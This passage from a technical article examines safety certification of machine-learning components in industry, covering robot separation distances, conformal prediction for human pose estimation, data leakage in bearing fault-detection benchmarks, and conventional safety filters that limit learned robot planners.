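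The person's walking accounts for nearly two-thirds of the distance. Designers have to assume 1.6 metres per second if the system does not measure how fast people move, and Bricher and Müller use 2 metres per second within the last half metre. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, uses the higher figure for a reaching hand or arm. For a light curtain, C is eight times the amount by which the smallest detectable object exceeds 14 millimetres, so a curtain that detects 30-millimetre objects needs an extra 128 millimetres. Bricher and Müller leave C out for a depth camera because Z_d already includes depth uncertainty, and the example also omits it.

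### What slow computing costs

Every extra 100 milliseconds of computing time lengthens T_r and adds 26 centimetres to the protective distance, because the person walks another 16 centimetres and the robot moves another 10. The increase is larger for a faster robot. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example with a tool speed of 5 metres per second, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping time of 100 milliseconds. The distance is 0.236 metres, excluding the terms that depend on the sensor. An image-processing model that added 300 milliseconds would increase this to about 2.2 metres.

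Delays of that size are realistic. Bricher and Müller tested four kinds of deep-learning model on a robot that tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other tasks there. When the worker came too close, the robot slowed to a speed at which contact would be harmless. The table gives each model's longest measured delay, the distance a person walks in that time, and the average time the robot took to finish the job.

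| Method | Longest delay | Person's movement | Average cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose estimation (locates joints) | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 22.8 s |
| Body recognition (draws a box around the person) | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 24.8 s |
| Body segmentation (marks the person's pixels) | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 25.6 s |
| Body-part segmentation (marks each part separately) | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | 27.0 s |

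The slowest model tied for the shortest cycle time, about 15% below the laser scanner's. It located people more precisely than the others, which partly made up for the delay. The test involved one person, one task and ten repetitions per method, and Bricher and Müller present it as a feasibility study.

The separation distances in the table are probably too short. They allow only 5 millimetres for the robot's movement, because reading its joint positions takes 3 milliseconds. But the formula applies the whole reaction time to both the person's and the robot's movement. If the robot is moving towards the person at 1.6 metres per second, the required distance could be nearly twice the one shown.

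For Z_d, they add one standard deviation to the average position error and call the sum an upper bound. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one in six is larger than that.

Himmelsbach and colleagues propose leaving S_h out of the required separation distance when the approaching object is a vehicle rather than a person. In their example, this shortens the distance by more than half. They distinguish people from vehicles using a thermal camera and a threshold of 24 °C. A vehicle above the threshold causes a needless but harmless slowdown, but if a worker's measured temperature is below it, the system omits S_h, the largest term in the formula, when a person is present. Beyond about two metres, the wider-angle camera of the two they tested could not reliably distinguish a scene with a person from one without.

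### From two cameras to a stop

Thumm and colleagues try to calculate the margin around a person using a method with a known error rate. Their system works in five steps.

1. Two colour cameras film the person from different angles. In each image, a neural network locates 13 joints and estimates how uncertain each location is.
2. Triangulation combines the two views into a position in space for every joint. The software also converts the uncertainties in the images into an uncertainty in space.
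3. A second network takes the last 50 poses, or two seconds of movement at 25 images per second, and predicts the next ten, or 0.4 seconds.
4. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, puts a sphere around each predicted joint that should contain the real one. The software joins the spheres of neighbouring joints into capsules and adds the thickness of the body part.
5. A conventional control program called SARA shield checks every 4 milliseconds whether the space the robot may occupy overlaps any capsule. If it does, the robot brakes.

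The networks therefore only supply SARA shield with estimates of where the person might be, and never command the robot directly. Safety depends on whether the capsules are large enough to enclose the person.

The whole chain takes a median of 66 milliseconds on a PC with a high-end graphics card, long enough for a person to walk 10 centimetres. A safety distance must be calculated from the worst-case time, but Thumm and colleagues leave real-time guarantees to future work. Because a new image arrives every 40 milliseconds, the software would also have to skip images or process several at once.

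More than half of the time goes to a monitor that checks for images unlike the training data. The motion network needs a complete two-second history, so if the system discarded every such image, and 5% of images were rejected independently, 92% of time steps would have no prediction. The software therefore fills each gap with the pose it predicted earlier and resumes accepting new predictions after three good images in a row. This keeps the robot moving, but Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee does not cover reused predictions.

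### Split conformal prediction

Suppose engineers measure how far the predicted wrist was from the real one in nine recorded movements that they did not use for training. In order, the errors are 1, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 13 centimetres. If a tenth movement is of the same kind as these nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so the chance that it is the largest is one in ten. A sphere with a radius of 13 centimetres around the predicted wrist will therefore contain the real wrist with a probability of at least 90%.

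For n calibration samples and a permitted error rate α, engineers sort the errors and use the one in position

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

as the radius, where the brackets mean rounding up. The new error is no larger than this radius with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The method is called "split" because it keeps the calibration data separate from the training data.

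Engineers can rank any score that grows as the prediction gets worse, not only a distance in centimetres. A common choice is the error divided by the model's estimate of its uncertainty, which gives larger spheres when that estimate is higher. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that the guarantee holds for any model, even a very poor one, because a poor model gets larger sets. This helps Thumm and colleagues, whose motion network is less accurate than published rivals. Its average joint error when predicting 0.4 seconds ahead is 69 millimetres, compared with 57 for the best rival.

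The number of calibration samples limits how small α can be. With nine samples and a permitted error rate of 5%, k would be 10, but there is no tenth error to use. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes this case explicit by giving a weight of 1/(n + 1) to an infinitely large error. The sphere then fills the whole factory, so the robot never moves. The smallest error rate with a useful sphere is therefore 1/(n + 1). An error rate of 0.1% requires 999 samples, the 0.01% that Thumm and colleagues aim for requires 9,999, and one in a million requires 999,999.

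Even this floor is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives how much the coverage varies from one calibration set to another. If the radius is the largest of n independent errors, the probability that the true error rate exceeds p is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for failure-free testing. With 9,999 samples, engineers can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Conformal prediction is a good way to choose a margin, but it does not reduce the amount of data needed to prove a very low failure rate.

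### When the guarantee fails

The ranking argument requires the calibration samples and the new case to be exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines this to mean that reordering the data leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Successive video frames violate this assumption because a wrist that is outside its sphere now will probably still be outside it a moment later. A worker who moves differently from the people in the calibration data also violates it.

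*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves a weaker guarantee for non-exchangeable data, in which coverage may fall below its target by up to η. An η of 0.1% raises an allowed error rate of 10% only to 10.1%, but it raises an allowed rate of 0.01% to 0.11%, eleven times as high.

The guarantee is also only an average over situations, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. If workers are crouching in 1% of predictions, an overall error rate of 0.1% allows the spheres to miss in one out of ten of those predictions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every situation without further assumptions about the data. Engineers can calibrate separately for crouching, but this requires thousands of examples of crouching.

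### Results on one test person

Thumm and colleagues used Human3.6M, a public data set of actors performing everyday activities in a motion-capture studio. They trained on five people, calibrated on half the recordings of a sixth and tested on a seventh. They compared their method with three others.

The method in the first row below uses a conformal factor that varies by joint and by how far ahead motion is predicted. The second uses a single factor for all joints and prediction times. The third keeps the learned pose but replaces the predicted motion with ISO 13855's assumption that a body part may move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. The last omits conformal prediction and uses the networks' own uncertainty estimates, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

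| Method | Joint positions outside their spheres | Median volume | Upper limit on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction, separate factors | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.09 m³ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal prediction, single factor | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.41 m³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Learned pose with ISO 13855 speed | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.69 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Networks' own uncertainty | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 0.01 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

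The last row gives the strongest evidence for calibration. With the networks' own estimates, 68 joint positions in 10,000 fell outside their spheres, when only one should have. The resulting limit corresponds to one dangerous failure in 62 hours.

The main method also missed its target, though by much less. The target was 1 joint position in 10,000 outside, and the result was 1.6. This may be chance, or the test person may move differently from the calibration person. Testing on one person is not enough to tell which.

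The median volume is 7.6 times smaller than with the ISO 13855 speed, so the robot should have to brake less often. The experiments did not compare cycle times, so it is unknown how much faster the robot would finish a job. The 15% that Bricher and Müller measured on a different system gives only a rough idea. Thumm and colleagues also tested their system on a real robot arm, which always stopped before the operator could reach it. That set-up used one depth camera instead of two colour cameras, so the figures in the table do not apply to it.

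### From 36 exceedances an hour to one in a million

At an error rate of 0.1%, a system that makes ten predictions a second makes 36,000 an hour, and in 36 of them the person will be partly outside the predicted space. PL d allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. To meet that limit by lowering the error rate alone, engineers would need an α of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ and some 36 billion calibration samples, which would take 114 years to record at ten a second.

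Fortunately, most exceedances hurt nobody. The wrist may leave its sphere on the side away from the robot, or the robot may be at the other end of its path. The error may also be smaller than the safety margin around the body part. A dangerous failure requires the robot to hit the person after the control program has judged the movement safe. If F is a failed prediction, D a dangerous failure and N the number of checks per hour, then

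$$\text{PFH}_D = N \cdot P(F) \cdot P(D \mid F).$$

With 36 exceedances an hour, fewer than one in 36 million is allowed to lead to such a collision. The manufacturer has to show separately that this limit is met, because conformal prediction covers only P(F).

Successive errors also depend on each other, so the 36 exceedances might come in a single run of 3.6 seconds, in which a person can walk nearly 6 metres. Such a run is far more dangerous than 36 isolated errors, most of which the next image would correct a tenth of a second later, even though the hourly average is the same.

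Multiplying by N remains valid when errors are dependent, because the average number of errors is the same whether they occur singly or in runs. Dependence does weaken the evidence for P(F), so Thumm and colleagues reduce their effective sample size. They measure how strongly failures cluster, divide the number of test predictions accordingly, and then halve the result because the data set contains two interleaved copies of each recording. For example, if clustering meant that ten consecutive predictions carried only as much information as one, 100,000 predictions would count as 10,000 before the halving and 5,000 after it.

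### How the paper reaches PL d

The calculation uses an N of 900,000 because SARA shield checks the robot's path every 4 milliseconds. A prediction counts as failed if any of the 13 joints is outside its sphere at any of the ten predicted moments. The test produced 436 failed predictions, and after the correction for clustering, the upper limit on P(F) is 1.3%.

For P(D | F), they took the failed predictions and replayed them in simulation, with the person at random positions and orientations within 10 metres of the robot and the robot at a random point in a pick-and-place movement. In 265 billion placements, the robot hit the person four times after the program had judged the situation safe. Four hits give an upper limit of about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ at the very high confidence level they chose. The result is

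$$900{,}000 \times 0.013 \times 8.1\times10^{-11} \approx 9.5\times10^{-7},$$

just inside PL d, with an overall confidence of 99.999%.

This approach is an advance on quoting a detection rate because it connects a model's errors to collisions step by step and allows for statistical uncertainty. But the 99.999% figure covers less than it seems to. The simulation used 265 billion placements but only 436 failed predictions, all from one person, so it replayed each failure about 600 million times. This gives a very precise estimate of how dangerous those 436 failures are, but no information about other kinds of failure.

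Suppose one failed prediction in 500 is of a worse kind, such as an arm predicted on the wrong side of the body, and leads to a collision in one placement in a million. The chance that 436 independent failures include none of this kind is 42%. But with P(F) at its upper limit, this kind alone would cause 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, a rate that meets only PL a. To rule this out, the manufacturer needs data from more people and movements, and extra placements will not help. Thumm and colleagues also call for a larger and more diverse set of motion data.

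The monitor for unfamiliar images offers little protection here. It flagged only 2 of the 436 failed predictions and classified the images and movements behind the rest as normal.

The result also depends on how the factory uses the robot. In the simulation, the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each operating hour. If the danger grows in proportion to that time, 2.5 minutes would exceed the limit for PL d, and 23 minutes would put the system in PL b. The calculation also assumes a single person and leaves out test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres per second. ISO 13855 also assumes that people move no faster than this, but a worker who snatches a hand away may well exceed that speed.

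### What remains for the certifier

A PFH_D of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ is 95% of the PL d limit, not counting hardware failures. Adding the combined 6 × 10⁻⁷ from the camera electronics, computer and power switches in the earlier example would bring the total to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, or PL c.

The system also has only a single channel, so Thumm and colleagues conclude that it cannot by itself satisfy Category 3, which requires the safety function to survive any single fault. In KEBA's interview *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the automation company's staff explain that the 2025 edition no longer requires Category 3 for PL d if the PFH_D is low enough. The system's PFH_D is too close to the limit to make a strong case for that exception.

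A product that uses the ISO 13855 speed seems more promising. Its limit of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ leaves room for the same hardware, with a total of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, and it does not need a network to predict what the worker will do next. But the robot would have to keep a greater distance from people, and the doubts about the test data would remain. A second channel, such as a laser scanner with a small protective field close to the arm, could stop the robot when the cameras place a worker in the wrong position.

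## Fault detection from machine vibration: tests on real sensor data

Researchers often use the same few bearings to train and test models that detect faults from machine vibration. The accuracy they report is frequently above 99%, but it drops sharply on a bearing that was not in the training data. The camera system's safety figure has a similar problem, because all the failed predictions it is based on came from one person.

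### From a damaged bearing to an alarm

A rolling bearing carries a shaft on a ring of balls or rollers. If the outer ring has a pit, each ball strikes it in passing. For N balls of diameter d, running on a circle of diameter D with contact angle φ, and a shaft that turns f times per second, the number of strikes per second is

$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{N}{2}\,f\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right).$$

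With nine balls, d/D = 0.2, a contact angle of zero and 30 revolutions per second, the formula gives 108 strikes per second. For a pit in the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus, and the result is 162 strikes per second.

Each strike makes the surrounding metal ring briefly at a much higher frequency. Envelope analysis traces how the strength of this ringing rises and falls, which reveals the rate of 108 strikes per second. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, give their model the envelope spectrum, the bearing's geometry, speed and load, and simpler statistics such as kurtosis, which rises when a signal has sharp peaks. Other models learn their own features from the raw signal.

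Zeleny and Gawron (2026), in *Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals*, monitored a factory's broaching machine, which cuts the teeth of ring gears with a long toothed tool. A sensor near the workpiece clamp measures vibration in three directions, and software turns each stroke's signal into an image of frequency against time. A neural network trained only on normal strokes compresses and reconstructs each image, and a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. This method suits a factory that has recordings of thousands of normal strokes but hardly any labelled faults.

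Most such models only help to plan maintenance. But if a model is used to stop a grinding spindle before its wheel bursts, it performs a safety function and needs a performance level. Even when a model does not trigger an automatic stop, a fault it misses can injure someone. For instance, a technician may work beside a running spindle because the display shows no fault, or the model may replace inspections, as in the earlier example of the robot's brake. These risks exist whether or not the model legally counts as a safety component.

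### One bearing for almost every fault

The most widely used test data come from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) in Ohio. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes how the experimenters made them. They used sparks to erode pits of 0.18 to 0.71 millimetres in a bearing's inner ring, outer ring or one of its balls. They then ran an electric motor with a bearing at each end and recorded the damaged bearings' vibration for about ten seconds at each of four motor loads. The data include only one pair of healthy bearings, and in the part researchers normally use, the recordings for each combination of fault type, pit size and position in the motor come from a single bearing.

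A model needs many examples, so researchers cut the recordings into short windows. A ten-second recording at 12,000 measurements per second gives 58 windows of 2,048 measurements. Many researchers then shuffle all the windows and set aside, for example, 20% for testing, which causes the same problem as shuffling video frames. About 96% of the test windows (1 − 0.2²) will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, from the same bearing in the same mounting.

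Putting windows from the same recording in both the training and test sets causes data leakage, in which a model can score well by using information it will not have in real use. Every window of a recording has the same label, so the model can label a test window correctly by recognising the recording, without detecting a pit. Splitting the data by motor load keeps the windows of each recording together, but the same damaged bearing still appears in both sets with the same label.

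Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, using simulated data for which they could calculate the best possible accuracy. They simulated 24 healthy and 24 faulty bearings, with three noisy features that indicated a fault and 48 that only identified the individual bearings. No classifier can exceed 90.3% accuracy on new bearings, but both of the classifiers they tried scored higher on bearings from the training set. This leaky test also favoured the classifier that was worse on new bearings once the training set had four or more bearings.

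### The same model with a different test set

Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022), in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, questioned how researchers divide the CWRU data and proposed splitting it by pit size, which puts different damaged bearings in the training and test sets. Rosa and colleagues report that accuracy was 95% with a split by load and 53% with the split by pit size. Abburi and colleagues (2023) found a smaller drop for a simple classifier, from 85.8% to 69.5%. A McMaster University study, *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, applied six methods to two other data sets and found drops of over 40%, depending on the split.

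In such comparisons, moving bearings from the training set to the test set leaves fewer to learn from, and that alone may make the model worse. Vieira and colleagues ruled this out by training each model once and changing only the test set, which makes theirs the strongest re-analysis. They measured the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a signal with a given fault than to one without it. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows their results for a neural network that received the raw vibration signal.

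| Data | Only new bearings in the test | Training bearings in the test, at another load or stage of damage | Unused parts of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Paderborn University | 54% | 87% | 99% |
| University of Ottawa | 87% | 90% | 100% |

The CWRU row is hard to interpret because each model trained on just three recordings and every bearing has its own pit size, so a new bearing also meant a new pit size. The test also left out healthy bearings, so it measured only how well the model tells fault types apart. The Paderborn test is more realistic because it includes healthy bearings and natural damage. The model did little better than guessing on it, but reached 77% with the envelope spectrum as input. The gap is small for Ottawa, probably because the experimenters recorded every bearing both before and after it was damaged, so recognising the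 bearing does not reveal whether it is faulty.

In a separate test with more CWRU training bearings, the best neural network reached 75% on new bearings. A random forest, an older method that needs less computing, reached 85% with hand-picked features. Leaky tests may therefore have made neural networks look better than they are, since larger models can memorise more.

The practice is still common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one did not explain its split. Seventeen reported results above 97%. When a vibration model has a near-perfect score, a safety assessor should ask which bearings were in the test set.

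In a follow-up paper at a 2026 conference, *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik tested how well models perform under six kinds of change. They used macro-F1, a score that combines missed faults and false alarms for each class and then averages over the classes. A perfect score is 1.

| What changed between training and test | Best macro-F1 |
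|---|---|
| Motor load (CWRU) | 1.00 |
| Artificial damage in training, natural damage in the test (Paderborn) | 0.64 |
| Operating condition (Paderborn) | 0.54 |
| Bearings with larger pits (CWRU) | 0.51 |
| Sampling rate, from 12 to 48 kHz (CWRU) | 0.36 |
| Unseen bearings (Paderborn) | 0.36 |

Despite the title, the motor-load test uses the same damaged bearings for training and testing, so its perfect score is weak evidence that the model can detect faults in unseen bearings. The low score on the sampling-rate test was partly avoidable, because the researchers kept the same number of measurements per window without converting the signals to a common rate. Each test window therefore covered only a quarter as much time as a training window. The result in the last row comes from only four unseen bearings, but it agrees with the Paderborn result above.

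Whole machines differ even more than bearings. Zou and colleagues trained one large model on ten public data sets and reached 99.4% accuracy when every data set contributed to both training and testing. When they left out each data set in turn and tested on it, accuracy was between 20% and 63%, and below 50% for nine of the ten. The model separated healthy from faulty bearings with 63% to 91% accuracy, but public data sets contain mostly faulty bearings, so a model that always output "faulty" might do as well.

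A few labelled samples from the new machine raised accuracy greatly. On one data set, five samples per fault and operating condition raised it from 20% to 96%. However, the researchers took these samples from the same data set as the test samples, and they do not report separating the two groups by bearing. Part of the gain may therefore again come from the model recognising individual bearings.

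### A protocol for factory signals

A company with ten similar machine tools might want a model to warn of damaged spindle bearings. Before cutting any recording into windows, its engineers should divide the data by machine, for example six for training, two for choosing the settings and the alarm threshold, and two held back for the final test.

They should also divide the data by period, so that the test includes later wear, tool changes and a different season. Zeleny and Gawron did this with 5,000 early strokes for training and 5,000 later ones for tuning and testing, although all came from one machine. Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor when there is no record of which bearing was where, and keeping neighbouring sensors together because they pick up each other's vibration. *Toward Multimodal Industrial Fault Analysis* (2026) describes a chain-conveyor data set that keeps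 all segments from one operating condition on the same side of the split. This prevents leakage between windows, but does not by itself stop a model from recognising a component that appeared in its training data under another condition.

Every recording needs a calibration record that lists the sensor's serial number, position, sampling rate and sensitivity at the last check, as well as the machine's speed, load and product. Without these details, nobody can later tell a change in the machine from a change in the sensor.

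Inspectors should confirm the labels by opening the bearing or examining the tool. In the broaching study, one of the two authors labelled the test strokes by looking at the same kind of image the network receives. Force measurements had shown him what typical faults look like, but he did not check every stroke against them. If a fault leaves no visible trace in the image, the stroke is labelled normal, and the test cannot show that the model missed it. For the same reason, inspectors should also open a sample of the bearings believed to be healthy.

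Engineers can also seed faults by damaging a bearing on purpose. They then know the size of the damage and when it began, and do not have to wait years for a failure. But a spark-eroded pit differs from natural damage, which spreads unevenly and may come with poor lubrication or a second defect. The Paderborn researchers who created that data set had already found that models trained on artificial damage did poorly on natural damage. Seeded faults are good for checking that the sensor and software respond at all, but engineers have to measure the detection rate on natural faults. They should also remove and refit some healthy bearings, because the model may otherwise learn to detect signs of reassembly instead of damage.

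For the final test, the engineers freeze the model and its threshold and run it once on the two unseen machines, including at the highest permitted speed and load. In one of the data sets that Zou and colleagues used, accuracy was 88% when training left out the lowest speed and 63% when it left out the highest. If the engineers use the final test results to improve the model, they need another unseen machine for the next final test.

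The number of bearings tested limits how precisely engineers can estimate the miss rate, even if each recording is cut into many windows. The Ottawa test sets had up to 240 windows but only 24 recordings. If a model detects all 20 damaged bearings in a final test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, however many windows the engineers use. By the 3/n rule, showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 damaged bearings with none missed, and few factories will ever collect that many. A plant that wants to drop a brake inspection therefore cannot justify it by testing the model alone. It would do better to keep the inspection but do it less often, or to keep a conventional vibration limit that trips independently of the model.

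### When most alarms are false

Faults are rare in a real factory, unlike in public data sets. Suppose that 10 of a plant's 10,000 bearings are damaged, and that a model detects 90% of damaged bearings and raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy ones. It reports 9 damaged bearings and about 100 healthy ones, so only one alarm in twelve is real. With prevalence π, detection rate s and false-alarm rate a, the general formula is

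$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+a(1-\pi)}.$$

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a model that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate in this plant.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic. Vieira and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 6.5% on the Ottawa data and 24% on the Paderborn data, at 90% detection of inner-ring faults on new bearings. The Ottawa rate would produce about 650 false alarms in the example plant, and maintenance staff who repeatedly open sound bearings will eventually stop responding to the alarms.

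The broaching results look much better. About 1% of the strokes were anomalous, the model found 91% of them, and 91% of its alarms were correct. But the published rates are all consistent with a test set of 22 anomalous strokes, in which the model found 20 and raised two false alarms. If so, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%. Another way of scoring the same network's errors gave no false alarms but missed half of the anomalies. That trade-off might be acceptable for quality control, but hardly for preventing injuries.

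A second, independent check can filter the alarms. If a grease sample confirms 90% of real faults and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, the example plant is left with 8 real alarms and 5 false ones, but it misses two damaged bearings instead of one.

### Drift, new sensors and new products

A model that passed its tests can become less accurate if the sensor signals change. If an accelerometer loses 10% of its sensitivity, an alarm set at 4.5 millimetres per second goes off only when the true vibration reaches 5.0. Kurtosis does not depend on the signal's overall strength, so a model based on it is less affected, but a monitor that tracks only kurtosis will not detect the loss. Technicians can find the loss by testing the sensor on a shaker with a known vibration. Comparing the sensor with a neighbouring one also works, unless both have aged in the same way.

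Replacing a sensor causes a sudden change in the data, since the new one may have a different sensitivity, position or sampling rate. A reference run before and after the replacement, at a fixed speed and without a workpiece, will usually reveal the difference. Software can also screen out bad recordings. In *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines* (2026), seven fairly simple models did this with over 99% accuracy on turbines that were not in the training data. Data quality checks therefore seem to carry over to new machines far better than fault diagnosis does. But screening may well miss a sensor that reads 10% low, because its recordings still look plausible.

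A change of product can look like a fault in the vibration signal. Harder steel, for example, makes a cutting machine vibrate more. If operators raise the alarm threshold to stop the false alarms, they may miss real faults when they go back to softer steel. Comparing each signal only with earlier ones for the same product number avoids this, unless a new supplier delivers harder steel under the old number.

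In 2021, Wiemer and colleagues made an early proposal for managing such problems. They adapted the V-model, a development scheme from software engineering, to data quality in production systems. In their version, the left arm covers planning and installation, the bottom covers operation, and the right arm covers data processing. When engineers commission a machine, they record a "fingerprint" of its signals for later comparison. During operation, they log maintenance and other events, and software checks the incoming data for missing files, gaps and outliers.

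The proposal covers the whole path from sensor to decision, but it has no rule for separating training data from test data. Even a complete, accurate and well-documented recording can leak information between the two. Wiemer and colleagues applied their proposal in several research projects, including one on tool monitoring, but gave no figures for how much it improved the results.

Windmann, Schieseck and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Industry 4.0*, reviewed 55 sources and found that data quality and availability were among the most frequently raised problems. They also call for regular retraining and monitoring during operation, and note a lack of reliable standards. The rules for splitting data came from the leakage studies. Drift has received less attention. Knap and colleagues list sensor ageing and long-term change among the conditions their benchmark does not yet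 cover.

Regular retraining can hide a failing bearing, because the damage also changes the signal slowly. If engineers retrain a system every month on recent data that they assume is normal, the growing damage becomes part of the baseline and the alarm may never sound. They can prevent this by keeping the vibration signature recorded at commissioning as a fixed reference, and by inspecting the bearing before they accept new data as normal.

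## Learned robot control kept within limits by conventional safety functions

A conventional limit that trips independently of a model can back up a bearing monitor, and it can also allow a learned program to control a robot. The program proposes movements, and a simpler function that engineers verify separately limits the robot's speed, force or workspace, or stops it. The learned planner behind a light curtain in the example cell works this way. The design corresponds to the supervision and back-up architectures in ISO/IEC TR 5469.

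Control engineers call the limiting function a safety filter. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes its three parts: a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the robot safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides any action the monitor flags. In the Simplex architecture, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises, a verified baseline controller replaces the high-performance one when safety is at risk. Other filters change the proposed command only as much as needed to keep the robot safe.

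If an arm can brake at *a* metres per second squared, its highest safe speed at a distance *d* from a boundary it must not cross is √(2*ad*). With *a* = 5 and *d* = 10 centimetres, that is 1 metre per second. A Simplex design and a minimal filter can both enforce this limit without information about how the planner chose its speed. If the planned speed is 1.5 metres per second, the Simplex design might stop the arm, while the filter would cut the command to 1 and lower it further as the arm got closer.

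### One cycle of the limiter

People move, so a limiter that protects them has to repeat its check many times a second. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to teach a simulated arm to reach its goal around a working person. The planner proposes a new intermediate goal about five times a second, and the limiter runs about 250 times a second. Each cycle has four steps:

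1. The limiter takes the planner's latest goal, a set of joint positions, and conventional software calculates a path to it.
2. To the next 4 milliseconds of that path, the software adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a full stop.
3. It calculates all the space the arm could sweep before it stops, and all the space the person could reach in the same time if no joint moves faster than 2 metres per second.
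4. If the two spaces do not overlap at any moment, the arm moves for 4 milliseconds. If they do, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

Suppose the tool is moving at 1 metre per second towards a hand 60 centimetres away, and the arm can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 0.2 seconds to stop. Leaving out measurement error and computing delay, the gap must be larger than

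$$\underbrace{1\times0.004+\frac{1^2}{2\times5}}_{\text{arm}}+\underbrace{2\times(0.004+0.2)}_{\text{hand}}\approx 0.51\text{ m}.$$

The movement passes the check. If the hand then approaches at 1 metre per second, the gap shrinks by 8 millimetres per cycle and the check fails after about 50 milliseconds. The arm brakes, perhaps before the planner has produced a new movement. If the worker pulls the hand back, a later check can pass and the arm speeds up again without stopping first.

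The safety proof works by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a step only if a verified stop can follow it. It therefore always has a verified stop available, whatever the planner proposes. Early in training, the planner's proposals were random.

A limiter can also permit gentle contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method so that the arm may touch a person if its kinetic energy is below the injury threshold for that body part. The software first checks whether the arm could clamp the person against something, because people can withstand contact forces up to 20 times higher when they are free to move away.

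Thumm and colleagues criticise a simpler rule in the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2, which treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. At that speed, a moving mass of 10 kilograms has 0.3 joules of kinetic energy and a mass of 100 kilograms has 3.1 joules, so contact at the same speed can be harmless with one robot and painful with another. The rule also suits only blunt robots. A limiter that enforces its limit perfectly can therefore still let the robot injure someone if the limit is wrong.

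### What the manufacturer still has to prove

With a limiter of this kind, the manufacturer no longer has to prove that the planner was trained on representative data or that the planner behaves sensibly in unfamiliar situations. The manufacturer can also retrain the planner without restarting the count of failure-free hours, as long as the assumptions behind the limiter still hold.

The safety claim now depends on those assumptions. Thumm and Althoff assume that a sensor measures the person's position within a known error, and that the arm follows its calculated path exactly. The 2024 version also requires a known limit on the measurement delay. In the laboratory, a motion-tracking system can meet these conditions. In a factory, using cameras and a neural network to locate people would bring all the difficulties of person detection back into the safety function. A light curtain avoids them,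 but the robot then has to keep further away from people. The manufacturer also has to measure the braking distance with the heaviest permitted workpiece and worn brakes.

The switch-over needs its own evidence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned control for physical machines, points out that a filter needs recent measurements with justified error bounds, a correction the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation finds no solution. It also describes giving each batch of commands an expiry time, because an arm might otherwise keep following an old command after its planning computer freezes. If the planner and the limiter share a computer, a burst of work in the planner could delay the limiter, so the survey suggests reserving memory bandwidth or using separate controllers.

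A proof about the algorithm does not cover the hardware. The sensor, the limiter's computer and the power switches still need a performance level.

Some safety filters are themselves learned. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), one trained network estimates whether an action is safe and another supplies the fallback. This may work well in practice, but it puts machine learning inside the safety function, so a certifier would need the same evidence as for a learned person detector.

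### Hitachi's simulated robot arm

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes how the institute tested a combination of safeguards in a project for Hitachi. A simulated robot arm had to move a cube to a target position while a worker entered its workspace in different ways. The team trained the motion planner by reinforcement learning, which gives no guarantee about the planner's output.

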